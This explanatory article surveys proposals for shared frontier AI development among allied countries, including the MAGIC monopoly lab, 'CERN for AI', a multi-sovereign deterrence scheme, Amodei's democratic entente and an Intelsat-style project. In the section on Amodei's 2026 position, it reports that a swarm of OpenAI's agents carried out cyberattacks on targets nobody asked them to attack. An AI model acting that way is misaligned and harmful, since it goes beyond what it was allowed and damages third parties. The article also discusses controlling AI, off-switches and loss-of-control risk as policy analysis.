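# Allied coalitions and shared frontier AI development across several countries

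## What it means for several countries to share a lead in AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build these models today, and most of the world's governments can only buy access to them. Several proposals would have a group of allied countries build the most advanced AI together, or at least jointly control the resources needed to build it. Some would set up one international laboratory and forbid everyone else to compete with it, while others would keep laboratories private and share only chips, data centres and permission to use the resulting models.

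### What goes into a frontier model

A company trains a model by running a program that works through an enormous quantity of text and other data, adjusting billions of numbers step by step until the model predicts and acts well. These numbers, called the model weights, are the finished product. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without the company's permission, which is why plans for shared AI devote so much attention to who keeps the weights. Some companies publish their weights, and these models are called open-weight models. The leading US companies mostly keep their weights secret and sell access to their models over the internet.

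Training and running a model both take compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply in large data centres. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. Authors write these large totals as powers of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is a 1 followed by 26 zeros, and a run of 10^27 FLOP is ten times bigger. Very few firms can make the chips or the machines that make them. A supply-chain step that only a few suppliers can perform is called a chokepoint, because those suppliers can hold up everyone else. The usual example is the Dutch firm ASML, which builds the lithography machines that print the finest chip patterns.

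A developer can also get close to the frontier by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer has to use the stronger model enough to collect those outputs, but doesn't need to steal its weights.

Many of the proposals plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. Some definitions are stricter than others. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from the research organisation Forethought, adds that the system must do the work more cheaply than human experts, and acknowledges that this is a much higher bar than some people have in mind. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

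How long a takeoff lasts matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to share a lead. The argument for a short takeoff is that a more capable AI can do more of the work of improving AI. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, compared this feedback to interest on a bond. An investor who spends the interest gains a fixed amount each year, so the total gains follow a straight line, y = mt. An investor who buys more bonds with it gains in proportion to what the fund already holds, dy/dt = my, and the fund grows exponentially, y = e^(mt). The speed depends on the growth rate m, which nobody could determine in advance. The growth rate also determines how large an advantage a head start gives. A developer three months ahead is about 19 per cent more capable than its rival if ability doubles every year, but eight times as capable if ability doubles every month.

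### One project, one country or the whole economy

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a series of blog posts, without ever agreeing, whether an AI takeoff would happen inside one project or across the whole economy. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI rewriting its own design might go from unnoticed to stronger than the rest of the world within weeks. Hanson put the chance of such a jump below 1 per cent, and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10 per cent. Hanson argued that powerful tools need thousands of small improvements from a large community of builders and users, so a project that works alone and shares nothing falls behind. In *Foom Debate, Again*, a later restatement, he noted that the gains from the three great accelerations of the past, the arrival of humans,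 farming and industry, had spread more equally each time. Yudkowsky answered that trade restrains a leader only while the leader still needs other people's goods.

Kaj Sotala, who summarised the debate for the book, expressed Yudkowsky's point about dependence as a formula from computer engineering. If a fraction f of a group's performance depends on some capability, and that capability improves n-fold, the group's overall performance improves by a factor of 1/[(1 − f) + f/n]. Suppose AI makes software research a thousand times faster, but software research is only half of what a project needs and the other half is chips and electricity from outside. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of just under two. If software research is 99 per cent of what it needs, the factor is about 91. The formula is crude, but it shows why a country with no laboratory might still influence how fast the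 country with the best one advances, as long as it sells something the leader needs and cannot make.

In Hanson's judgement, the two men disagreed most about locality, which is how concentrated the lead is during takeoff. One firm may hold the lead, or one country, as the United States did in the few years when no other state had nuclear weapons. The lead may also be spread over the world economy. Bloc-level locality falls between the single country and the world: a group of countries holds the lead together, and nobody outside the group does.

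The 2008 posts by Hanson and Yudkowsky come close to discussing a shared lead in one place. Hanson had listed factors that decide how far the winner of a technological contest gets ahead of the rest. One was "sharing deals", in which rivals own large stakes in one another and so care less about who wins and share more information. Yudkowsky added compacts, which are binding agreements to divide the proceeds of a risky venture and which leave the parties less unequal afterwards. A coalition of states is a compact of this kind, but it is less clear whether it can bind a government that is about to win, since no court can enforce it on states as courts enforce agreements between firms.

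The combined AI strength of a coalition can be misleading. The United States and any other country together lead the world in AI, but only because the United States already does. One way to tell whether partners really share a lead is to ask what each would still have if the coalition broke up.

### Six things that countries can pool

The answer depends on what went into the pool, and there are six main candidates.

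- **Chips and their supply.** Countries can promise one another first call on advanced chips, or agree on buyers that none of them will serve. The designers, factories and toolmakers sit in different countries, so governments can strike such a deal without owning a laboratory between them.
- **Data centres.** A coalition can spread the buildings, and the power stations behind them, over its members. Forethought would put half of a joint project's data centres in the United States and the rest in the other founding countries.
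- **Money.** Governments can buy shares in a project, or commit years ahead to buying chips so that manufacturers dare to expand.
- **Researchers.** The people who know how to train frontier models work for a handful of companies, and many come from abroad. Forethought counts their goodwill as a reason for Washington to want partners: foreign researchers may grow uneasy about helping to build AGI if it would leave one country dominant.
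- **The weights.** Each member can hold a full copy. Or, if engineers can make it work, each can hold one part of an encrypted file, so that no government can run the model on its own.
- **The decisions.** Somebody has to settle what to train, when to pause, what rules the model should follow and who may use it. Members can divide that authority by votes, vetoes or a shared board.

Chips, money and model weights are affected very differently when a partnership breaks down. A supplier can stop shipping chips, but those already delivered keep working. Money is gone once the project has spent it. A partner that has a copy of the weights keeps it, so weights are the most durable thing a partner can receive and also what a leading country will be slowest to hand over.

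A country that shares in one of the six does not necessarily share in the others. For example, a country might host a data centre by providing land and a grid connection, while an American company installs its own chips there and uses them to run a model that it trained at home. The host government would collect taxes and might get a discount on the service. It would have no usable copy of the weights, no vote on how the company trains the next version, and no way to keep the work from moving elsewhere when the contract ends. It could cut the power, but its own hospitals and ministries would lose the service too.

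### Joint development and access

That host country has access, meaning permission to use a model or chips that somebody else controls and can withdraw. In joint development, several governments together pay for, oversee and own the training of a frontier model. Forethought's plan includes both. Members of the project would own shares in it, and member governments would vote. Countries that stay outside but agree not to train frontier models would get cheap, restricted use through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model and receive answers without getting the weights.

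A treaty might guarantee a country access to another country's AI models for decades and penalize any breach. For a country that mainly wants better hospitals and more productive firms, good access may be worth more than a small stake in a laboratory that falls behind. But the country providing access can still revoke it, as the US government did in June 2026 when it temporarily cut off foreign customers of the US company Anthropic from the company's two strongest models.

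Open-weight models fit neither category. Once a government has downloaded one, the developer cannot take it back, but the government had no part in deciding how it was built and has no claim on the next version. These models limit how much a country can lose in any bargain over access, because a country cut off from the best model can still use the best free one. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) calls the gap in usefulness between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives the frontier premium. When the premium is small, a share in the lead and the power to withhold it are both worth little.

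### The position in December 2026

The strongest public models come from three US companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among these three, which face dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, many of them open-weight.

The gap between open-weight and proprietary models can be partly measured. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each leading open-weight model's score on a common index and found the first day a publicly available proprietary model had reached it. On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, which an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177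 days behind. Lags of two to six months at release have been common since 2024.

The size of the gap depends on the skill being measured. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap in cyber capabilities about twice as long as Kimi's, with GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai as the best open-weight model. Both comparisons leave out unreleased models, so the gap to the best model inside an American laboratory is probably larger than either figure.

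No group of governments has built a frontier model. Governments have so far made agreements about the inputs to AI and the terms of its use. Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on AI, advanced manufacturing and economic security, had grown to 24 member countries by June 2026, according to The Sentinel's *US-Led PaxSilica Alliance Expands to 24 Countries, Strengthens Global AI Cooperation* (2026). That month, the leaders of the G7 group of large advanced economies discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, as iTnews reported in *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

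Most of the interest in going further concerns the middle powers, countries with significant economic or technical weight other than the United States and China. They are far behind those two countries, which have a large share of the world's compute, top researchers and investment. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match either country alone, but that together they can keep a meaningful degree of choice. Proposals differ on how the middle powers should combine and whether the group should include the United States.

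The most centralised proposal would give one international laboratory a monopoly on frontier training, so that it could slow down at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking it. A second would build on the American lead by having allies contribute chips, money and talent to a project that Washington directs, in return for a share of the results. A third would create a joint laboratory without the United States, to develop a frontier model that no American administration could switch off. Supporters of supply-chain alliances would leave the laboratories where they are and pool chips and data centres instead. The data-centre deals in the Gulf extend this approach to states rich in capital and energy. Some analysts would have middle powers forgo a joint laboratory and seek influence through the things the leading countries still need from them, such as specialised equipment, independent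 testing of models and neutral inspectors for agreements.

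## One international laboratory with a monopoly

Many plans for regulating AI would have auditors test a model after a company has trained it. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, argued that this is too late, because a system may gain dangerous abilities quickly during training. They argued that somebody has to watch the training and be able to abort it, and concluded that this requires all such training to happen in one international facility and be illegal everywhere else.

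*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) likens a single international AI laboratory with a monopoly to the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch Plans of 1946, under which an international authority would have controlled the dangerous stages of atomic energy. The United States offered to give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb, rejected the proposal, and it was never adopted.

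### How MAGIC would work

MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to train AI with more than a set amount of compute. The suggested ceiling is 10^24 FLOP. The proposal also describes a version with two thresholds. Developers whose training runs passed the lower threshold would face domestic audits and reporting requirements, and runs above the higher one would be illegal by default. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, would continue as before.

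Enforcement would begin with the cloud companies, which rent computing power to almost all AI developers and already track how large their customers' jobs are. Each signatory would order the cloud companies on its territory to refuse jobs above the ceiling, and the signatories would monitor one another. To make the ban last, they would also have to keep a directory of chips and refuse to export chips, chip designs or chipmaking equipment to any country that stayed outside the treaty or broke it. In 2023 this looked manageable. The compute researcher Lennart Heim, whom the proposal cites, thought that fewer than a hundred actors, and probably about thirty, could gather enough chips to train a leading model.

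The ceiling's proponents accept that it would have to fall over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, a 2026 proposal that builds on MAGIC, puts the gain from more efficient training at about threefold a year. Improvements made after training add roughly another threefold, for a total of nearly tenfold. If the gain is a factor of g each year, a ceiling that holds ability constant has to fall to 10^24/g^t FLOP after t years. With g = 3, a ceiling set in late 2023 would have dropped to about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP by late 2026. With g = 10, it would have dropped to 10^21 FLOP, a thousandth of its original level. Each reduction brings smaller buyers of chips under the ban. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence, meaning AI far more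 capable than any human, on widely available hardware. A cap on compute can therefore delay superintelligence by some years, but probably not indefinitely.

The laboratory would work slowly on purpose. Researchers would start with models about as capable as the best existing ones and redesign them until they could prove them safe. Only then would they try something stronger, and without a proof they would stop and wait for new evidence. Safer designs tend to be less capable and less attractive to customers, so competing companies have a reason to skip them. A monopoly could use them without losing customers to rivals. The safety research could itself be dangerous if it leaked. Researchers might learn to get the same ability out of a smaller and more transparent model, and somebody could then apply the method to the largest models and make them far stronger. The laboratory would therefore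 vet its results before sharing them, even with scientists from member countries.

Security would resemble that of a nuclear weapons programme. The laboratory's computers would have no connection to the internet. Its scientists would work in separate compartments under close personal monitoring, face prison for disclosing secrets, and promise not to do similar work after leaving. The MAGIC proposal suggests a neutral host such as Singapore. As evidence that a large project can be kept secret, it cites the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak. That project stayed largely hidden from the public, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. Leaks to rival powers could be harder to prevent at MAGIC, which would employ scientists from those powers from the start.

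Any country could join MAGIC. Under the proposal, the United States and China would champion the project with an initial group of supporters and promise this openness early on. Joining the ban would not by itself let a country's scientists into the laboratory, since only those who passed checks on expertise, security and conflicts of interest would do the most advanced work. For most members, MAGIC would therefore be closer to access than to joint development, because they would give up the right to train frontier models and receive whatever the laboratory released.

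The first benefits would be scientific results from narrow systems like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. Such knowledge costs almost nothing to copy, so every member could have it. General-purpose systems would come later and might automate a large part of paid work, creating profits to divide. The proposal calls for an equitable division but includes no formula for it.

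The MAGIC proposal also leaves out a voting rule and a budget, and it acknowledges that it does not address whether the plan is politically feasible or which laws would enforce the ban. Under the plan, the United States and a few other countries that host most advanced AI development would each impose a national ban, the bans would grow into a treaty, and the treaty would found MAGIC. The proposal's main precedent is the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals damaging the ozone layer. But manufacturers of those chemicals could switch to a safer substitute, while countries that joined MAGIC would give up frontier training before anyone had a safe alternative.

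### What a "CERN for AI" takes from CERN

Supporters often compare the idea to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear*, a public pitch for MAGIC, promises that "like CERN" it would take AGI out of the hands of private firms. CERN did not do this for physics, because no firm was racing to build particle colliders. MAGIC would resemble CERN in pooling money. At CERN, several countries share a machine that few of them would pay for alone, and scientists come from all over the world to use it. CERN has the only Large Hadron Collider because of its cost, and anyone else may lawfully build another. Several companies already fund frontier AI themselves, and MAGIC would have to make them stop.

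CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* limits the laboratory to fundamental research, rules out work for military requirements, and obliges it to publish its results or make them generally available. The international institute at Dubna in Russia has a similar rule, according to *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025). Governments can accept this openness because a measurement of the Higgs boson gives none of them an advantage over the others. A frontier model can write software, help to design weapons and earn a great deal of money, so MAGIC would restrict access to its models. CERN is good evidence that states will share the cost of a big machine for decades, but much weaker evidence that they would hand over a technology they compete for.

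Many people who use the phrase "CERN for AI" do not mean a monopoly. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists one version for public goods such as clean energy, another for safety research, and a third that would consolidate frontier development. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes a safety project with its own engineers and compute that would study models under agreements with the companies. The project would depend on those companies because such a body needs privileged access to their best models, as Chatham House observes. Some Europeans use the phrase for a European laboratory, as in the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*.

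*A CERN for AI is a distraction* makes the fair objection that the proposals of this kind that would materially improve safety, such as a pause combined with a merger of all the companies, are probably unrealistic, and that the others would not do much for safety. It proposes starting with a treaty that bans specific dangers and adding inspectors later, on the grounds that enforcement and political will are scarcer than research.

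### Gathering the chips in a few places

*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes a Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, which keeps the monopoly but changes what the inspectors look at. A new international organisation would gather most of the world's frontier compute into a small number of secure sites, starting with the largest existing data centres. The paper gives three reasons to doubt that a treaty could police AI spread over many owners and places. Developers can split a training run between data centres and lose only some efficiency. Much of a model's ability now comes from inference (running the finished model, often for longer or in many copies), which a limit on training would not restrict. States also cheat, as the Soviet Union did when it signed the convention against biological weapons while secretly running a programme of about 40,000 people, which Western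 intelligence put at a tenth of its true size until defectors came forward.

Under MAGIC's ceiling, an inspector has to find out what each large group of chips is computing. If nearly all advanced chips had to be kept in a few known buildings, the inspector could instead count the chips leaving the factories and arriving at those buildings, and a big cluster anywhere else would be a breach regardless of its use. This works as long as only a handful of firms make the chips. The organisation would also monitor everything that passes between the AI systems and the outside world, and members would share technologies the AI invented. A quota system could later allot compute by population and need, so that today's leaders would not keep their advantage permanently.

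The organisation is modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four neighbours under a common executive. The Community went from a French proposal to working institutions in a little over two years. The proposal would also write a threat of sabotage into the organisation's rules, which the Community never had. This idea comes from a theory called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which holds that a great power will sabotage any rival AI project that threatens its survival, and that each side's knowledge of this keeps both in check. Members would have shared off-switches, and the data centres would be far from cities, so that a state could bomb them as a last resort without killing many people.

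The author is "uncertain whether this overall approach is net positive", and the doubt seems justified. The United States would have to put its most valuable machines where others could easily destroy them, and trust foreign governments to judge when that was necessary. Also, only members with long-range missiles could use this last resort.

### If China or the United States stays out

A ban slows only the countries that sign it. If MAGIC waits a year for a proof that its next model is safe, any outsider less than a year behind can overtake it. By Raschka's measure, China is about three months behind, so if China stays outside the treaty, the laboratory might lose its lead by pausing for even a few months.

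MAGIC would respond to a country that refuses to join by cutting off its supply of chips. That could work against China for some years, but according to the deterrence strategy, the leverage will shrink as China builds up its own chip industry. Members would then have to choose between tolerating a rival and using force. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, would forbid its signatories to build superintelligence. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the treaty provides for sanctions against others who try and, if sanctions fail, explicitly accepts targeted cyber and military operations against their facilities. Such operations against a country with nuclear weapons could start the war the treaty is meant to prevent.

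An American refusal would do more damage. MAGIC's founding sequence begins with an American ban, and the companies with the strongest models are all American. Without the United States, the members would ban themselves from work that the leading country continued. The deterrence strategy's fallback for this case is an open coalition rather than a world monopoly. A few European countries would start it, invite others such as Canada, Japan and South Korea, and use their places in the chip supply chain to bargain for access to frontier models. If no broad agreement arrives before AI takes over much of AI research, the author would also give up the monopoly and settle for a joint project of democracies under American leadership, which would pause at that point.

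Given its stated aims, the United States would probably refuse a single international laboratory for now. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump in September 2026: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They see little public evidence that China is racing towards superintelligence, and worry that American talk of a race could start one. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the two governments jointly back a single laboratory. An agreement between them would settle the hardest membership question, but everyone else would depend on the terms they agreed. Forethought prefers a smaller American-led project modelled on Intelsat, the satellite organisation. It judged that a global project under the United Nations would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but harder to achieve and liable to stall in the Security Council.

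### Whether the builder matters

Even if everyone signed the treaty, some people who share the fears behind MAGIC would object to letting it exceed the compute cap. The cap exists because nobody, including an international staff, knows how to control AI built with more compute. Governments will want to exceed the cap for their own projects if doing so is plainly safe, and if the cap is so high that crossing it might be fatal, MAGIC shouldn't cross it either. A ban without exceptions is also easier to defend in public than a rule that lets one group do what is too dangerous for everybody else.

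Part of the reply is that the number of developers matters even if their identity does not. Rendall and colleagues describe the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor decides the outcome for all. If each of ten developers has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe and building it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single laboratory. The real reduction in risk is probably smaller, because developers who use similar methods will make similar mistakes. A lone laboratory also has no peers to catch its errors, and the MAGIC paper concedes that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety.

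The rest of the reply is the promise to stop when there is no proof of safety. The MAGIC proposal does not specify what would count as proof, and it acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence for the hoped-for safer designs. Governments that had joined for the medicines and economic growth would push for more capable systems. The objection would apply in full if the laboratory gave in to them. If it resisted, MAGIC would in effect be a ban combined with a research institute, and most of the objection would no longer apply.

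A middle course is to treat AI systems differently depending on what they can do. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* argues that plans for international projects, including its author's own, have neglected the option of speeding up helpful abilities while restricting dangerous ones, such as those of a superintelligence that acts on its own with wide powers in the real world. MAGIC does this to a small extent by exempting narrow systems, but a limit set in FLOP applies equally to helpful and dangerous models of the same size.

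Andrea Miotti, one of MAGIC's three authors, has since co-written a plan that puts the ban first. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge, Kasten and Newport, 2024) begins with national measures meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, followed by international institutions and then the scientific groundwork for powerful AI under human control. The plan still includes a joint laboratory, called GUARD, which Rendall and colleagues count among the proposals for an international monopoly. ControlAI, the campaign group that published the plan, was still presenting it as its comprehensive proposal in *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025), a submission to the US government.

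### Who would control the only laboratory

Whoever directed the world's only advanced AI would have enormous power. Forethought lists the abuse of that power and weaker innovation as drawbacks of centralising development, and less racing and more time for safety as benefits. MAGIC's secrecy makes abuse harder to expose, because a scientist who faces prison for talking would find it hard to warn anyone that the laboratory's leaders are misusing it. Most member governments would also have few people inside to notice.

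According to the deterrence strategy, however, power will concentrate even without an international monopoly. Once AI does most AI research, the companies with the most compute will outgrow the others and absorb them, and governments that insist on human decisions will fall behind those that don't. A national monopoly is no safer in this respect, because an American one could empower a dictator at home, as Rendall and colleagues note. An international body can at least be designed with limits from the start. The proposed laboratory could use its advanced AI only for a few purposes, chiefly to make later systems safe and to build defences. Its leaders would serve fixed terms, a parliament could dismiss the executive, and a large enough minority of member states could force a pause against the leadership's wishes.

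These limits are better than anything in the MAGIC paper, but they mostly give members ways to stop the organisation, and members can't stop an abuse they haven't detected. National officials would oversee the work continuously, but the organisation would have the most capable AI in the world, and the officials could use only what it allowed them to. The executive of the European Coal and Steel Community had no such advantage over the governments that supervised it.

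## A project led by the United States with its allies

A coalition led by the United States would require less of Washington than a worldwide monopoly on frontier training. The monopoly would need American consent, which Washington has little reason to give. In a coalition, American companies and the allied chipmakers they depend on might stay ahead of China long enough to set the rules. Some supporters want only an alliance that shares chips, safety standards and defence, with private companies still building the models, while others want a single project that the allied governments own together.

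### The entente argument

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known case for the alliance, which he called an entente, in a 2024 essay. The physicist Max Tegmark quotes the essay's central passage in a hostile reply, *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024). Under Amodei's plan, democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. They would use the resulting lead to build military superiority, and would also offer the benefits of AI to every country that supported them, much as the United States offered civilian nuclear technology in its Atoms for Peace programme of the 1950s. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better to stop competing and take the same offer. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet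 Union collapsed. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* interprets this as a plan to turn a lead into a permanent advantage, big enough to win democratic reforms from the autocracies.

The idea had support outside the AI companies. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) urged the United States to start working hard with its allies to secure a democratic advantage in frontier AI. Its four authors included Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND.

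The argument depends on how much military power AI will confer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei asked readers to imagine a data centre holding the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million each working on military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and other tasks. He thinks a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He also fears an autocracy could use AI to make its repression permanent. If he is right on both points, a lead of a few years could permanently settle which kind of government dominates the world.

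Tegmark accepts that AI will be this powerful but draws the opposite conclusion. He calls the race to AGI a "suicide race". The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but he argues that both sides lose this race if either finishes, because people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. Most work on aligning language models, he argues, trains them not to say harmful things but does not settle what their goals are. The first AGI would probably be even harder to control, since it would combine language models with memory, tools and other programs. In his view, an entente would virtually guarantee that China raced too, and both sides would then cut corners on safety.

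A small calculation shows where the two men disagree. Let w be the chance that democracies finish first, and c the chance that whoever finishes first keeps control of the AI. The future scores 1 if democracies lead with AI under control, 0 if nobody controls it, and v if an autocracy leads with AI under control. The expected score is c[w + v(1 − w)]. Suppose, for illustration, that racing raises w from 0.5 to 0.9 but lowers c from 0.8 to 0.6. If life under a dominant autocracy is as bad as losing control (v = 0), racing raises the score from 0.40 to 0.54. If it is half as good as the best outcome (v = 0.5), racing lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.57. People who agree on every probability can therefore disagree about the entente. Tegmark also thinks c is very low for anyone who scales quickly, so finishing first would be worth little.

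Tegmark proposes instead developing "tool AI", which people can control and use to reach specific goals, and holding back AGI until its makers can give quantitative safety guarantees, as the makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors must. He expects the United States and China each to adopt such standards out of self-interest, then press the rest of the world to follow. That seems optimistic, because a government has this interest only if it believes AGI would escape its control. A government that believes Amodei's account of the military stakes would also be tempted to exempt itself.

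Other critics doubt that a Chinese lead would be so dangerous. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay in the magazine Current Affairs, notes that Amodei expects the Chinese people to suffer most from AI-enabled repression, and objects that authoritarian rule at home does not make a country a threat to others. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy, minerals and logistics also decide wars. This is a good question about a lead of a few months, but it has less force against a lead of three years, particularly if AI can speed up manufacturing and weapons research. However, nobody has yet shown that democracies could open a three-year lead.

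### Amodei's position in 2026

Amodei still wants the coalition. In the June essay he gave it six aims:

- sharing chips and chipmaking equipment among members and denying them to adversaries
- coordinating rules on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks
- spreading the economic benefits, for example by harmonising the approval of new medicines
- defending one another with AI and against it
- refusing to use AI for repression at home
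- cooperating if AI causes mass unemployment

Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs. Democracies would join first, and other countries could follow if they met the standards. There would be no joint laboratory, so members would get access without developing the technology together.

The entente that Amodei proposed in 2024 was to scale AI quickly. But in September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and that democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In November, he rejected a full pause in *We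 Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. But a slowdown among democracies, like a pause at MAGIC, can last only as long as their lead. China is about three months behind, which is probably far too little, even allowing for unreleased American models. To gain a year or two, democracies would have to extend their lead or bring China into the slowdown. Anthropic maintains that democracies have a substantial lead in compute, partly because of export controls, so tighter controls might extend it.

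Amodei would keep the controls while negotiating with China on safety. This is possible in principle, since the United States signed arms-control treaties with the Soviet Union while restricting exports to the Soviet bloc. But a government that expects the coalition to isolate it has less reason to believe that a proposed slowdown is about safety. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that risks on the scale Amodei describes call for rules that extend beyond any one coalition. It would give a body with wider legitimacy the power to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

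### How Intelsat worked

Supporters of a jointly owned project can cite Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, which built and ran the first global network of communications satellites. The United States could have developed the technology alone but chose to share it. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, studies Intelsat's early years as a possible model for AI.

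The United States was losing the space race in April 1961, when the Soviet Union put the first man into space, but it was ahead in communications satellites. The telephone company AT&T wanted to build its own network of satellites in medium orbits. The satellites needed expensive ground stations, which were profitable mainly on traffic between the United States and Europe. But the government wanted to reach developing countries and win them over to its side in the Cold War. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company under some government influence, and told it to set up a global system with other nations. In August 1964 the United States, a group of European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that made Intelsat the owner of the system and COMSAT its manager.

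Members put in capital and paid for the service they used. Their votes depended on their share of use, which the founders first estimated from international telephone traffic. Long-distance domestic calls counted too, so traffic with Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico added to the American total. The United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes. Its share shrank as others joined, but the agreements capped the newcomers' total at 17 per cent and guaranteed the United States at least 50.5 per cent, enough to block any decision.

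The United States could not pass everything alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed its votes plus another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 per cent between them, so at least one European country had to agree. On some of these matters, including budgets, contracts and launches, the additional requirement dropped to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. A united Europe could therefore delay a launch but not stop it if the other three allies sided with Washington. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously.

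Besides a minority vote, the allies received a return on their capital, free access to all inventions and technical data, the right to own their ground stations, and contracts in proportion to their investment if their firms' price and quality were competitive. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. The United States got a quick success, the support of countries whose consent it needed for ground stations and radio frequencies, and the choice of design. Intelsat used geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the Equator and work with simpler ground stations. Its first satellite was launched in April 1965, and the network covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

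American control of Intelsat was temporary, as both sides had expected. In return for a fast and favourable interim deal, the United States had promised to negotiate a permanent one. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent, however much the country used the system. COMSAT stopped managing Intelsat after a transition that ended in 1979, and members gained a procedure for setting up separate regional networks. Competition from regional satellites and then from fibre-optic cables weakened Intelsat, and its members privatised it in 2001.

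Intelsat is good evidence that the United States can accept limits on its control of a strategic technology when it wants its partners' support, but it is weaker evidence about AGI. Intelsat's members mostly shared a commercial service, because militaries built separate satellite systems for their secret communications, whereas a general-purpose model may be as useful to an army as to a bank. Governments had also done much of the early satellite research, while private firms now lead in AI and own almost all the chips. However, the United States needs its allies more this time. It could have put up satellites without them, but its AI companies rely on chips from Taiwan and on Dutch chipmaking machines. Forethought expects this to make a bargain more attractive to both sides but slower to negotiate, since allies with more leverage can hold out for better terms.

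### An Intelsat for AGI

In January 2026, MacAskill developed the precedent into a detailed plan, including a draft treaty in plain English. Forethought published it as work in progress, with a warning that many of the details are probably wrong. The project would have nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries, which already share intelligence: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are included because they are essential to making advanced chips.

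Taiwan is essential too, but the plan leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. China is not a founder either, because MacAskill presumes that Washington would refuse. Both could then buy shares as ordinary members, as could the European Union, any other country, and companies worth more than a trillion dollars. This makes the coalition more open to China than the early entente, in which adversaries would have to give up competing before they shared in the benefits.

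Members would help pay for the project and stop training frontier models outside it. The draft treaty limits training outside the project to 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the ceiling suggested for MAGIC in 2023. A developer could exceed this limit with the project's approval and under supervision, to ensure that the new model did not learn to automate a meaningful part of AI research. The project could change the limit as training methods improved.

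The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the models. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt, and would own the resulting models. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. He thinks this is worthwhile because a decisive lead would let the developers slow down or stop at dangerous moments, and because a project with so much money would attract the companies.

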